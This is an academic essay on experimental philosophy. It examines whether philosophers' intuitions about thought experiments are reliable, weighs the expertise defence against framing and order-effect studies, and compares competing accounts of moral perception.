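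Premise 3 is not entirely true, since philosophers can correct some errors without experiments. Anyone who notices that her intuitions about heaps of sand contradict each other knows that at least one of them is false, and may keep the stronger one. A reader of the disease case could rewrite it in terms of deaths and see that the two versions are equivalent. But she would have to think of doing so, and she cannot detect the influence of the wording by introspection. Weinberg adds that people tend to overestimate their ability to catch their own mistakes, because they don't count the ones they miss. Philosophers' training may give them some protection, but whether it does is also a question for experiments.

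Experiments can show, for example, that 70 per cent of people approve under one wording and 50 per cent under another, but they cannot show whether approval is right. Philosophers could therefore use Weinberg's tests to identify verdicts they should distrust, but they would need other grounds for deciding what to think instead.

### The calibration problem

Cummins's comparison of intuition with a telescope is part of a more general argument for doubting intuition, which he made before any of these experiments. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, observes that reflective equilibrium follows the way scientists adjust theories and observations to each other, and he thinks any authority the method has comes from this likeness. But scientists can calibrate the instruments that produce their observations. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his critics could reasonably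 ask whether the telescope had created them. Cummins says the right response was to point it at things of known size, shape and distance and see what distortions it introduced.

To check intuitions in the same way, philosophers would need a list of right answers to compare them with. In *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Irikefe sets out Cummins's conditions for such a list. It has to cover the questions that intuitions are about, and it cannot consist only of cases on which everyone already agrees. It also cannot come from intuition or any other source that needs calibrating. Only a fully worked-out theory, supported on other grounds, seems to qualify. But a philosopher who had such a theory of knowledge could use it to decide whether Smith knows who will get the job, and would not need her intuition. Cummins concludes that intuition is useless, because philosophers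 can calibrate it only when they no longer need it.

Irikefe replies that vision would fail the same test. An eye specialist checks a patient's sight with a chart, but she relies on her own sight to do it, and any colleague who tested hers relied on his. Similarly, when Galileo tried his telescope on objects of known size and shape, people knew those sizes and shapes largely by looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes the same point about every source of belief. If each source needs support from another, that one needs support from a third, and so on without end. Either nobody is justified in believing anything, or the demand for such support is too strong.

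This seems a good reply to Cummins, but it does not show that we have as much reason to trust intuition as vision. Sight and touch could easily have disagreed about the shapes of things, but they mostly agree. Irikefe objects that touch needs calibrating as much as sight does. That is true, but agreement between two independent sources is some evidence that both are accurate, even if neither has been calibrated. Intuitions about knowledge or right action have no such independent check, since nobody can see or touch the wrongness of pushing the man in an imaginary case.

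Weinberg and several colleagues think that Cummins overlooked a less demanding kind of calibration, which they call extrapolative. Galileo arguably used this kind when he tested the telescope on towers and other objects on earth, then assumed that it would work equally well when pointed at the moon. Martin Horky, one of his opponents, attacked this assumption. Weinberg's group doubts that philosophers can yet calibrate their intuitions even in this way, while Irikefe thinks they can.

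The argument from instability does not depend on Cummins's demand. People can reasonably trust a source that nobody has checked, and stop trusting it when they find evidence that it goes wrong.

### Whether the doubt spreads to all judgement

Williamson objects that the sceptical argument threatens judgement in general. People seem to use the same ability to decide whether Smith knows who will get the job as to decide whether a colleague knows when the train leaves. If instability discredits the first judgement, it seems to discredit the second too. Weinberg responds by limiting the challenge to judgements about far-fetched cases. Horvath worries that this limit is arbitrary and suggests that critics could instead target judgements used to establish what is possible or necessary, a use that is typical in philosophy and rare in everyday life.

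Machery also denies that he is a sceptic about ordinary judgement. He thinks people are good at telling knowledge from ignorance and right from wrong in normal circumstances, and usually judge well about situations they only read about. On his view, philosophical cases have "disturbing properties" that interfere with these abilities. The cases tend to be unusual, separate things that normally go together, and make it hard to distinguish the details of the story from the point at issue.

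Cappelen, in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, replies that unusual cases can be very easy to judge. Nobody has met an orange elephant, but people have no trouble saying that one is running. Machery answers that the colour has no bearing on that question. So Cappelen imagines a room that contains two pink elephants, one orange one and one grey one. Seven more orange elephants walk in, and the question is how many orange elephants there are now. The colour matters to this question, which is still easy to answer.

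The elephant example shows that unusualness does not always cause error, but Machery could say that it makes error more likely. Gettier's case is a better test of his explanation. Machery cites it as a case that separates justification and truth from getting things right by reliable means, yet he accepts that verdicts on it do not seem to vary between groups. So a case can have one of the properties he considers disturbing without the demographic variation that the property is supposed to help explain. The disease case raises the opposite problem, because a choice between public health programmes is not especially strange, yet wording still affects it. A critic who relies on such effects will find it hard to confine the doubt to philosophy.

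Machery also has to generalise from the cases experimenters have tested to untested ones. According to *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, he gives three reasons for doing so: the tested cases are typical, philosophers use them as models when they write new ones, and most interesting cases share the disturbing properties. But the tested cases are not a random sample. Some may have become famous because people disagree about them, in which case less famous cases could be more stable.

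Some intuitions seem robust. Liao points to the two clear cases that the Truetemp experimenters used for comparison. Dave sometimes has a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, and is right about half the time. Karen, a chemistry professor, has read in a leading journal that mixing two disinfectants produces a poisonous gas. Almost everyone says that Dave does not know how the coin will land, even when he is right, and that Karen does know about the gas. The experimenters needed these verdicts for their comparison, and an earlier study used Dave's case to check that participants understood "know" in the intended sense.

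Liao admits that agreement does not prove a verdict is true. But someone who distrusts intuitions because they vary has no such reason to distrust the ones about Dave and Karen. These cases do little to help philosophers choose between theories of knowledge, though, because almost any theory gives the same verdicts on them. Gettier's case is more useful because most groups of people agree about it, while theories give different verdicts.

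The argument may also undermine itself. Machery's claim about when people should suspend judgement is itself a judgement about what they ought to believe, and it is not obvious what supports it other than that it seems true. A reviewer of his book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* warns that such a broad prohibition may rule out some of his own premises. *X-Phi within its Proper Bounds* (2024) similarly objects that the premises are either self-defeating or unjustified once Machery makes them precise. A sceptic who doubts only moral intuitions, and relies on other intuitions about what people are justified in believing, can avoid this problem.

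### Whether philosophers rely on intuitions at all

Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen think the whole dispute rests on a mistake about what philosophers do. Horvath reports that, after closely studying well-known texts, they concluded that philosophers argue for their verdicts and do not cite intuitions as evidence. Gettier, for example, points to the mismatch between Smith's evidence and what makes his belief true. If this explanation is what supports the verdict, it hardly matters whether people's immediate reactions to the story are stable.

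This does not describe every text equally well. Thomson's informal poll about pushing the man looks like an appeal to what people find obvious. More importantly, arguments have premises, and Gettier's explanation assumes that a person lacks knowledge when her evidence is unconnected, in this way, with what makes her belief true. Many readers presumably accept this because it seems right to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes the general point that an argument may never mention intuitions even though they justify people in accepting its premises.

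Machery agrees with Cappelen and Deutsch that verdicts on cases are ordinary judgements and not products of a special faculty, but he says that the experiments still cast doubt on them. If ordinary judgements are mostly sound, he has to explain what goes wrong with these verdicts, and he uses the disturbing properties to do so.

Horvath thinks philosophers should always argue for their verdicts, even when they have strong intuitions. One advantage is that reasons are easier to check than reactions. Suppose someone prefers the certain option in the disease case because it guarantees that 200 people will live. A critic can point out that this reason applies equally to the version about deaths, so if she prefers the gamble there, she has to change one of her answers or find a better reason.

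## Whether philosophical training makes intuitions more reliable

Most of the people in the experiments described so far had no training in philosophy. Many philosophers reply that the results therefore show little about their own intuitions, just as a survey of passers-by would show little about how well physicists can predict the path of a projectile. Philosophers call this reply the expertise defence. In full, it has five steps:

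1. The experiments that found unstable intuitions mostly tested people without philosophical training.
2. Philosophical training protects intuitions from the influences that affected these people.
3. So the experiments give little reason to think that philosophers' intuitions are unstable.
4. Philosophers test theories mainly against their own intuitions.
5. So the experiments give little reason to doubt the method of cases.

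Critics mostly attack step 2, but Timothy Williamson thinks they have the burden of proof. According to Buckwalter's *Intuition Fail* (2016), Williamson reasons that philosophy is a fairly normal academic discipline and that thought experiments are one of its distinctive tasks. He concludes that we should presume philosophers are better at them than lay people until there is evidence otherwise.

Training might improve a philosopher's intuitions, her reasoning about them, or her knowledge of the field. Suppose she reads the version of the disease case that describes deaths. If training has improved her intuitions, the wording will not sway her. If it has improved only her reasoning, the gamble may still seem right to her, but she may restate the case in terms of lives saved and notice that her intuitions conflict. If she knows the literature, she may recognise the case as an example of a framing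 effect. Any of these improvements could save her from a mistake, but only the first would make her intuitions more reliable, which is what step 2 claims.

Some evidence suggests that philosophers reason well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, cite one study in which philosophers did better than others on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, and another in which philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments than groups that included schoolteachers. Training may not be the cause, since people who already reason well may be more likely to take up philosophy. In a third study they cite, a 40-hour course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on a standard test of reasoning about if-then statements.

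### When practice leads to good intuitions

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often judge well quickly. They agreed on two conditions. First, the situations must contain regular cues, so that what a person can observe is a good guide to what is happening or will happen next. Second, she must have had long practice with feedback that quickly and clearly shows whether she was right. Confidence is no substitute for these conditions, because people who meet neither can feel just as sure.

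Chess meets both conditions. Everything relevant is on the board, a strong player has seen thousands of positions, and her bad moves tend to lose games. A fire commander can learn from heat, smoke and sound how a fire is likely to spread, and he soon sees whether it does. A neonatal nurse who judges at once that a baby has sepsis finds out from blood tests whether she was right. Professional investors who pick shares also get plenty of practice and know exactly how each share has done, but prices are too unpredictable for them to learn much from this experience.

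Ethics may well contain regular cues, since acts that involve deceit or injury, for example, are usually wrong, but feedback is harder to get. If a philosopher wrongly concludes that the bystander in the trolley problem may throw the switch, nothing happens to show her that she was wrong. In real life she could find out how many people died as a result of an act, but utilitarians and their critics disagree about whether the number of deaths settles what was right. Experience does correct some moral judgements, as when someone who thinks his teasing is harmless discovers that it has hurt a friend. But this corrects a mistake about the facts, and philosophers usually stipulate the facts of their cases.

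Philosophers do hear whether their teachers and colleagues agree with them, but feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and his hunches kept coming true because he was infecting the patients himself by not washing his hands in between. Something similar could happen in a seminar. If a teacher treats the usual verdict as correct and students learn to share it, their agreement will look like confirmation, whether or not the verdict is true.

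Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, use the psychology of expertise to challenge step 2 directly. They consider whether philosophers might have better organised concepts, mastery of established theories, or practical skill with hypothetical cases, and find no good reason to think that any of these protects their intuitions from error. As Buckwalter explains their argument, a clinician who misreads an X-ray may learn of the mistake directly, and others can check her reading against other evidence. Philosophers usually have neither direct feedback nor independent evidence to check their intuitions about justice or causation. The lack of independent evidence is a form of the calibration problem, and a philosopher cannot overcome it by considering more cases.

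This argument shows that experience in philosophy is not enough to establish expert intuition, but philosophers may still have it. They might have become more resistant to irrelevant influences without any feedback about the truth, and experimenters can test whether they have.

### Order and wording

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected all three groups' judgments to a similar extent. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, reports that 54 per cent of the philosophers who read the switch case first rated throwing the switch and pushing the man as equally bad, compared with 73 per cent of those who read the pushing case first.

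The order also seemed to influence which principles philosophers accepted. According to the researchers' version of the doctrine of double effect, harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a side effect of pursuing it. Of the philosophers who had read the switch case first, 62 per cent accepted this, compared with 46 per cent of the others. Everyone had read both cases by then, so some philosophers had apparently chosen a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

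Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their 2015 study to make any effect of expertise easier to detect. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to think of arguments against their initial reaction and to consider how they would respond to a different description of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

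Participants rated acts from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. On average, they rated throwing the switch slightly good (3.2) when it came first and slightly bad (4.2) when it followed a case of pushing a man or dropping him through a trapdoor. The rating for pushing changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. Order did not affect philosophers' ratings significantly less than other participants', although the study had at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting even a small difference between the groups in the size of this effect. One further analysis found weak evidence of a slightly smaller effect among philosophers (p = 0.08).

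The effect of wording was even larger. Participants read cases modelled on the disease case, and the table shows the percentages who chose the gamble in the first case.

| Group | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% | 40 points |

The gap between 47 and 40 points is not significant, so the study does not show that philosophers are worse. But the wording clearly affected their answers too. If one of the two options is right regardless of wording, at least about 44 per cent of the philosophers chose wrongly.

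Perhaps neither option is better, since both save the same number of people on average. A philosopher who thought so still had to choose one, and she made no mistake if she let the wording decide. But then her choice is not a verdict that a moral theory would have to explain. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested another excuse, that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. The certain option would then be better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have had the same effect on the second case people read, but answers to that case moved towards those other people gave under the opposite wording. They would also expect experts to know that the figures are meant to be exact.

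Of the philosophers, 77 per cent said they were familiar with trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, 40 per cent said they already had a stable opinion about them, and 20 per cent claimed expertise. The order effect was no smaller in any of these groups. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases as equally bad when the switch case came first, and 56 per cent when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. With only 99 specialists in the comparison, the researchers rightly do not conclude that ethicists are more easily swayed than their colleagues, but they found no sign that specialising helped.

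Reflection changed people's answers. Of those told to reflect, 39 per cent gave the two trolley cases equal ratings, compared with 54 per cent of the rest. But reflection did not change how much the order of the cases affected their answers.

Philosophers did better in one respect in the second study, where the order of the cases no longer made a significant difference to whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect. In one order 59 per cent accepted it, and in the other 62 per cent did. Kauppinen takes this as a sign that philosophers do not simply derive their principles from their latest verdicts. But the second study differed from the first in several ways, and too few philosophers took part under the original conditions for a proper comparison.

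### Other tests of philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases hardly affected verdicts on pushing the man in the footbridge case. But a study by Alex Wiegmann, Joachim Horvath and Karina Meyer, which Kauppinen describes, suggests that order can change even these verdicts considerably. The researchers gave professional ethicists a version of the footbridge case with nine people in danger, along with a complicated case in which the agent could also drop two people through a trapdoor or redirect other trains. When the simple case came first, 32 per cent thought it acceptable to push the man. When it came after the complicated one, 55 per cent did.

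Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) tested whether people judge their own acts differently from other people's. They argue that the expertise defence succeeds only if philosophers' intuitions both differ from lay people's and are less open to irrelevant influences. In their experiment, philosophers were more likely to say that they themselves would be obliged to turn the trolley than that someone else would be. Lay people showed a shift of about the same size in the opposite direction. The philosophers' intuitions therefore differed from lay people's but were apparently no less open to irrelevant influences. Kauppinen mentions an objection by Joanna Demaree-Cotton, who points out that people know morally relevant facts about themselves that they do not know about a stranger in a story.

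The effect may not exist in any case. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested it again in a large preregistered study and concluded that it was probably absent in both philosophers and lay people. They also mention another failed replication. In a related experiment, Tobia and colleagues found that a clean smell influenced philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's. Similar results about smells and tastes have replicated poorly, so this one needs a replication before it counts for much.

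Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing. In one story, Carl can make loud noises that will draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman in its path. Some participants read that the noises would result in the five being saved, others that they would result in the fisherman being killed, and all rated whether Carl should make the noises. This difference in wording had a significant effect on lay people but not on moral philosophers. The wording of a case modelled on the disease case influenced both groups. The other three kinds of framing had no significant effect on either group by the usual standard.

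Horvath and Wiegmann think the philosophers had a genuine advantage in the shark scenario, but the evidence is rather thin. When a reader asked, they accepted that the result would no longer be significant after a correction for testing several scenarios. Across all five scenarios, framing affected philosophers somewhat less, but this difference was not significant either.

In an earlier study, Horvath and Wiegmann found a clearer difference in judgements about knowledge. In one story, a little girl has a belief about how a coin will land. About 34 per cent of lay people agreed that she knew the outcome, compared with only about 4 per cent of epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge. The epistemologists were presumably right. They may have had a better intuition, or just been less likely to use "know" loosely for a confident guess that turns out to be correct.

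Epistemologists generally deny knowledge in the case of the real barn among fakes. Yet when Horvath and Wiegmann gave them similar stories in the same study, they tended to say that the person did know. This suggests that they were not just repeating what they had learned, but it is also awkward for the defence, because either the experts' intuitions or the textbook verdict must be wrong.

### What defenders can say

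Buckwalter replies that philosophers' mistakes do not show that they lack expertise, because genuine experts have biases too. Research on many professions shows that experts often do no better than novices, and sometimes do worse, when they make predictions or step outside their speciality. They can also gloss over details. One study that Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite found that the wording of the disease case swayed intelligence analysts more than it swayed college students.

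This seems right, but it does not save step 2, because the defence requires that training protect philosophers from the particular influences that affect lay people. A surgeon whose hands shake after a sleepless night is still an expert, but her patients have reason to worry about the next operation. Buckwalter himself thinks that comparing philosophers with other experts should help to identify when philosophers' intuitions are unreliable.

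Kauppinen argues that the experiments test for expertise under the wrong conditions. Philosophers normally consider a case in order to answer a theoretical question, and they compare it with other cases. Thomson, for instance, used the switch case to test Foot's principle about killing and letting die. A survey participant reads two stories in isolation and cannot learn what they are for by waiting 15 seconds. Kauppinen also objects to asking how bad an act is, since the usual question is whether it is permissible, and people can think that one of two impermissible acts is worse than the other.

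He explains order effects by what each case makes prominent. The footbridge case draws attention to the reason not to harm people against their will, so someone who then considers the switch case gives that reason more weight than she otherwise would. Since this reason and the reason to save more people are both genuine, he thinks philosophers can correct the imbalance by looking at a wider range of cases, including simple rescues in which one can save either one person or five. This is good advice, but it leaves open which cases make a fair set, since adding several rescues would make numbers prominent and adding several murders would do the same for harm.

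Kauppinen is not convinced that there is any way to test whether philosophers do better in their usual setting, other than using one's own judgement about other people's judgements. He also reports a worry from the philosopher Regina Rini, who has defended a similar view, that philosophers are most likely to be biased by views they already hold when they are in a theoretical debate. For example, someone who has published a defence of the doctrine of double effect may judge a new trolley case in a way that favours the doctrine.

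Kauppinen has a better case when he turns from intuitions to how philosophers use them. Philosophers often give little weight to verdicts they feel unsure of, and he cites studies in which lay people's confident verdicts were also more stable. Colleagues are quick to attack a verdict that depends on an irrelevant detail. If I object to turning the trolley only because I have just been thinking about the footbridge, someone who hasn't will probably disagree with me and ask for my reasons. This scrutiny helps with errors that vary from one philosopher to another, but it helps less if most philosophers learned the cases from the same textbooks, in the same order and wording.

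Argument may also change intuitions. In *Forming Impressions*, Elijah Chudnoff describes much of philosophy as philosophers talking each other into what they consider better intuitions, which doesn't require anyone to be an expert. This description fits when someone points out a feature of a case that others had missed. But if the argument alone produces the new intuition, Talbot's warning about counting the same evidence twice applies.

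Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, think both sides ask too general a question. They reject the claim that philosophers have better intuitions, but distinguish it from the claim that philosophers are better at eliciting, assessing and using them. They argue that even the second claim is unlikely to be true of all philosophers and topics, or false of all of them. Judgements about knowledge seem to draw on the everyday ability to work out what other people think, and a typical error is to expect a character in a story to worry about possibilities that only the reader has heard of. Verdicts against sacrificing one person to save many seem to depend more on a negative emotional response. Training that improves one kind of judgement may therefore not improve the other. Egler and Ross think the evidence already supports the expertise defence for at least one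 topic.

Judging the defence topic by topic fits the mixed results better than accepting or rejecting it as a whole. But it also gives up the defence's appeal, which was that philosophers could carry on without running experiments. Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody can tell from the armchair which cases philosophers judge better than lay people. On present evidence, an epistemologist has some reason to prefer her own verdict about the girl and the coin to a lay person's, but an ethicist has no similar reason to prefer hers about the trolley.

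## What it means to perceive that something is wrong

Suppose you round a corner and see some children pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire. Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, says that you do not need to conclude that this is wrong, because you can see that it is. If he is right, this is a case of moral perception. But wrongness has no colour, shape or smell, so one might object that you see only the children, the cat and the flames, and infer that the act is wrong.

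Harman thinks the contrast is less sharp. To see children set fire to a cat, you need to know about children, cats and gasoline. Someone without this knowledge would see something else, even with the same pattern of light on her retina. He counts an opinion as an observation if it results directly from perception, without conscious reasoning. Moral opinions can arise this way as easily as any others, so by this standard there are moral observations. They can conflict with your principles, and then you have to give up one or the other, as a scientist does when an observation conflicts with a theory.

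But this standard is easy to meet. Someone whose upbringing taught her that homosexuality is wrong may see two men holding hands and immediately think they are doing wrong. Harman himself asks whether your reaction to the burning cat is due to the wrongness of the act or only reflects a moral sense you acquired as a child.

### Seeing a case and reading about one

Most of the experiments on intuition used written cases, in which the writer has already decided which facts matter. Thomson's readers are told about the five workmen, the large man and the railing, so they do not have to notice them for themselves. Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, discuss an example by the philosopher Laurence Blum in which the characters do have to notice what matters. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train, and a woman is standing nearby with two fairly full shopping bags. John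 is aware of her but pays her no particular attention, while Joan notices that the woman is uncomfortable.

If a researcher asked John whether a healthy passenger should offer his seat to an uncomfortable woman with heavy bags, he would probably say yes. His intuition would be as good as Joan's, because the question includes the fact he missed on the train. A person can therefore judge described cases well and still overlook a great deal, so experiments on philosophers' verdicts do not measure how much philosophers notice.

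McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, adds that judgements about described cases are usually general. Someone who says that a doctor may not kill one healthy patient to save five is judging a type of act, while someone who sees a burning cat is judging a particular event. McGrath thinks witnessing an event can teach people that a type of behaviour they had thought harmless is wrong. For example, someone who sees nothing wrong with practical jokes may change his mind when he watches the victim of one.

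### Four accounts of moral perception

On the most literal account, wrongness is part of what we perceive, much as the colour of the cat is. Robert Audi, Andrew Cullison and Preston Werner have defended views of this kind. *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* (Tsu, 2020) describes Audi's version as the view that people perceive wrongness indirectly, by perceiving the ordinary properties that make an act wrong. The account would make some moral knowledge unmysterious, because you would know that the act is wrong in the same way as you know that the cat is on fire.

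The main argument for moral perception compares pairs of experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* explains how Susanna Siegel used such a pair to argue that people see causation. In one scene, a silhouette bumps into another, which starts to roll. In the other, the second silhouette moves off whenever the first approaches, so they never touch. The scenes seem to differ in more than shapes and movements, and Siegel thinks the best explanation is that only the first looks like one thing causing another. In Werner's moral version, two people watch a father hug his child. One is moved, while the other, who lacks emotional empathy, is not. Werner concludes that only the first person's experience presents the hug as good.

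This argument is weaker than Siegel's, which keeps the same viewer and changes the scene. Werner instead compares two viewers of the same scene. These viewers differ in their emotions by design, so the emotions may account for the whole difference.

In *Moral Experience*, Hutton argues that moral experiences are emotions. His main example is Fred, a utilitarian who has concluded after careful thought that slavery could sometimes be justified, but who rejects utilitarianism while watching the television series *Roots*. A viewer in Fred's position would feel horror and anguish. Hutton thinks a viewer who felt nothing would not have the moral experience, but someone who felt the same emotions without seeing slavery depicted, for instance while reading the book, would have it. The experience therefore seems to depend on the emotion and not on what the person sees.

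McGrath replies that the example of the reader proves less than it seems to, because people might learn from a book that slavery is wrong and still, on other occasions, see that something is wrong. In the same way, a reader of *The Scarlet Letter* can learn the colour of the letter without seeing it, yet experiences of colour are still visual. Hutton also has to explain why some people seem to perceive wrongs without emotion, such as a police officer who has seen hundreds of assaults and feels little at the next one. According to McGrath, defenders of Hutton's view can say that such people feel something too faint to notice. That may be true, but it makes the view hard to test.

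Pekka Väyrynen thinks that what feels like perceiving wrongness is a fast judgement based on ordinary perception. In an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Greg, a winemaker, tastes various qualities in a wine and judges it fine because of them. Michael, a connoisseur, says he can taste the fineness itself. Väyrynen sees no need to suppose that Michael tastes a property that Greg misses. Long practice has made Michael's step from the other qualities to the verdict so habitual that he no longer notices it. In the same way, a person with moral beliefs may pass from the sight of the burning cat to the thought that it is wrong to burn it. This explanation is simpler than one on which people also see wrongness, because everyone already accepts that people see shapes and movements and make quick judgements about them.

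Simplicity is an advantage, but it does not settle whether the step to a moral judgement belongs to perception or comes just afterwards. Introspection cannot settle this either if the step is too fast to notice. McGrath combines elements of several accounts. When you see a frustrated parent strike a child in a car park, the act looks cruel to you, though cruelty need not be part of what your visual experience presents. An unconscious process leads from the look of the scene to the judgement, and feelings help by drawing your attention to what matters and making the judgement easier to reach.

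Vance and Werner propose an account that does not depend on how far perception extends. They claim that attention tends to pick out the ordinary features that make a moral difference, such as a person's wince, and that changes in attention can change moral judgements and decisions. On this account, Joan can perceive better than John just by noticing the woman's discomfort, without seeing any moral property.

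Some of their best evidence comes from an experiment by Teoh and colleagues, who offered people a series of ways to divide money with an anonymous partner. Participants could accept each division or keep the default of $50 each. When they had only 1.5 seconds to decide, their generosity depended strongly on whether they looked first at their own payoff or at their partner's. When they had 10 seconds, it made no difference. On some trials the researchers forced participants to look at one payoff first, and this also affected their generosity, which suggests that attention was a cause of the choices and not just a sign of how generous people already were. Hochman and colleagues asked participants which side of a screen contained more dots. When the researchers paid them for choosing a particular side regardless of the answer, they looked less at the gaps that would have shown which side had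 more.

*Seeing Wrongness* (2024), a reply to Vance and Werner, argues that thought, more than perceptual attention, explains most of the findings they cite. This seems right about at least one of them. Anderson and colleagues showed people faces with neutral expressions alongside descriptions of what each person had done, such as throwing a chair at a classmate. They later showed a different image to each eye, so that the two competed for awareness. Faces that had been paired with descriptions of bad behaviour tended to stay in awareness longer. Since the faces were neutral, participants must have been relying on what they remembered.

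The attention account is also incomplete, because noticing what makes an act wrong is not enough for perceiving that it is wrong. A sadist may notice a wince as quickly as a kind person does, and enjoy it. A defender of this account therefore needs one of the other accounts, or something like McGrath's combination, to explain how the kind person goes on to perceive that the act is wrong.

### Three objections

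Harman's discussion of the cat leads to the best known objection, that wrongness does not cause anyone's experience of it. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton," the best explanation of his thought includes a proton that produced the trail. To explain why you think the children are doing wrong, it seems enough to mention the children, the fire and your moral sensibility. Whether the act really is wrong seems to make no difference. If people can perceive only what affects them, they cannot perceive wrongness.

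Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) give Nicholas Sturgeon's reply. He thinks the act is wrong because it is gratuitously cruel, so if it had not been wrong, it would not have been gratuitously cruel. The children might have been stroking the cat, for example, and you would not have thought they were doing wrong. Whether the act is wrong therefore makes a difference to what you think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a more general reply from Justin McBrayer. If wrongness is identical with some natural property, it can have effects like any other natural property. If it is a separate property that natural properties completely determine, a person who responds to the right natural properties is responding to wrongness, and not by accident, even if wrongness itself causes nothing.

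These replies show that wrongness could be perceptible, but not which reactions are perceptions. The woman who disapproves of two men holding hands could also say that she would have thought nothing of it if they had been doing something innocent. We think she is mistaken because we deny that holding hands is wrong, and we need more than a report of how the scene strikes us to defend that denial.

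A second objection is that wrongness has no look. Torturing a cat, stealing a wallet and breaking a promise have nothing visible in common. McBrayer answers that danger has no single look either. A rattlesnake looks nothing like a loaded gun, yet what people see can justify them in believing that something is dangerous. According to the encyclopedia entry, this reply does not address the most natural version of the objection, which concerns what it is like to experience wrongness, and defenders of moral perception have yet to describe that experience.

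The objection is mainly a problem for the literal account, because the others do not require wrongness itself to look a certain way. It is also weaker for more specific moral features such as cruelty, since cruel acts perhaps look enough alike for an experienced person to recognise one by sight. But some wrongs are invisible under any of the accounts. A man forging a signature on a cheque may look exactly like one signing his own name, and a witness who does not know whose cheque it is cannot see the difference.

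The remaining worry is about prior beliefs, which many philosophers use to explain how experience could present complex properties. They say that beliefs shape what people see, an idea known as cognitive penetration. A nature reserve volunteer who learns what Queen Anne's lace looks like, for example, may find that the plant starts to stand out to her. But if moral beliefs shape moral experience in this way, it is unclear how the experience could support the beliefs. Someone convinced that a neighbour's children are vicious may see cruelty in their rough play, and then treat what he has seen as proof. David Faraci raises a related problem with the example of Norm, who can see that Vera is angry only because he already knows that people who scowl and furrow their brows tend to be angry. If people likewise need moral knowledge to perceive that an act is wrong, Faraci concludes, perception cannot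 be where moral knowledge begins.

Denying that beliefs affect perception at all, as Firestone and Scholl's *Cognition does not affect perception* does, would only move the worry to the judgement that follows perception, which beliefs would then shape. A better reply is to distinguish the belief that shapes an experience from the belief that the experience supports. The volunteer's general belief about how the plant looks helps her to see that there is one by the gate, and this is not circular because she did not already know it was there. Similarly, the belief that cruelty is wrong may help you to see that these children are doing wrong. The man who suspects his neighbour's children does reason in a circle, because he counts an experience that his suspicion produced as fresh support for the suspicion.

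The reply concedes to Faraci that if you see the act as wrong only because you believe that cruelty is wrong, what you see gives little further support to that belief. But beliefs do not completely determine how things strike people. Fred, for example, was still committed to utilitarianism when he sat down to watch *Roots*.

### Moral salience

People can also come to suspect that their attitudes are distorting what they see. Iris Murdoch gives an example in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A mother thinks that her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife good-hearted but common, rude and childish. The mother always behaves perfectly towards her, so nobody could tell. After a time she reflects that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish, and certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see the young woman as refreshingly simple rather than common, and youthful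 rather than childish. Murdoch adds that the wife may have emigrated or died in the meantime, which rules out the possibility that the wife has improved.

Different features of her daughter-in-law now stand out to the mother-in-law as mattering morally, and she describes them differently. This is a change in moral salience. She has not learned a new fact, as she would if she heard that her daughter-in-law secretly gives money to charity. The change is gradual, unlike the sudden gestalt shifts that the philosopher Peggy DesAutels describes. Murdoch thinks it is a moral achievement, although the mother-in-law has behaved no differently and faced no decision. A theory that evaluates only actions could not evaluate this change. The example assumes that the second view is the just one. But a kind view can be mistaken, and if the daughter-in-law really was rude, the mother-in-law saw her more accurately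 at the start.

Barbara Herman, a Kantian, thinks that rules explain what people find salient. On the Kantian view, a person tests a proposed action by asking whether everyone could act on the principle behind it. But someone who does not notice that he is about to deceive his friend will leave the deception out of his principle, and the principle may then pass the test. So Herman adds what she calls rules of moral salience, which people acquire before they apply the test. These rules pick out features such as lying, stealing and helping as morally important, but they do not tell a person what to do.

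Tsu objects that no finite list of rules could cover everything that can matter morally. If you promise your girlfriend to wear yellow shoelaces on a date, their colour becomes morally important, but no sensible list of rules mentions shoelaces. Herman could reply that there is a rule about promises, and that anyone who takes it seriously will also be alert to what he has promised. Tsu answers that a man may be serious about his promises and still forget the shoelaces after a long day's work. If he puts the yellow ones on as soon as his girlfriend reminds him, it would be unfair to say he lacked the commitment.

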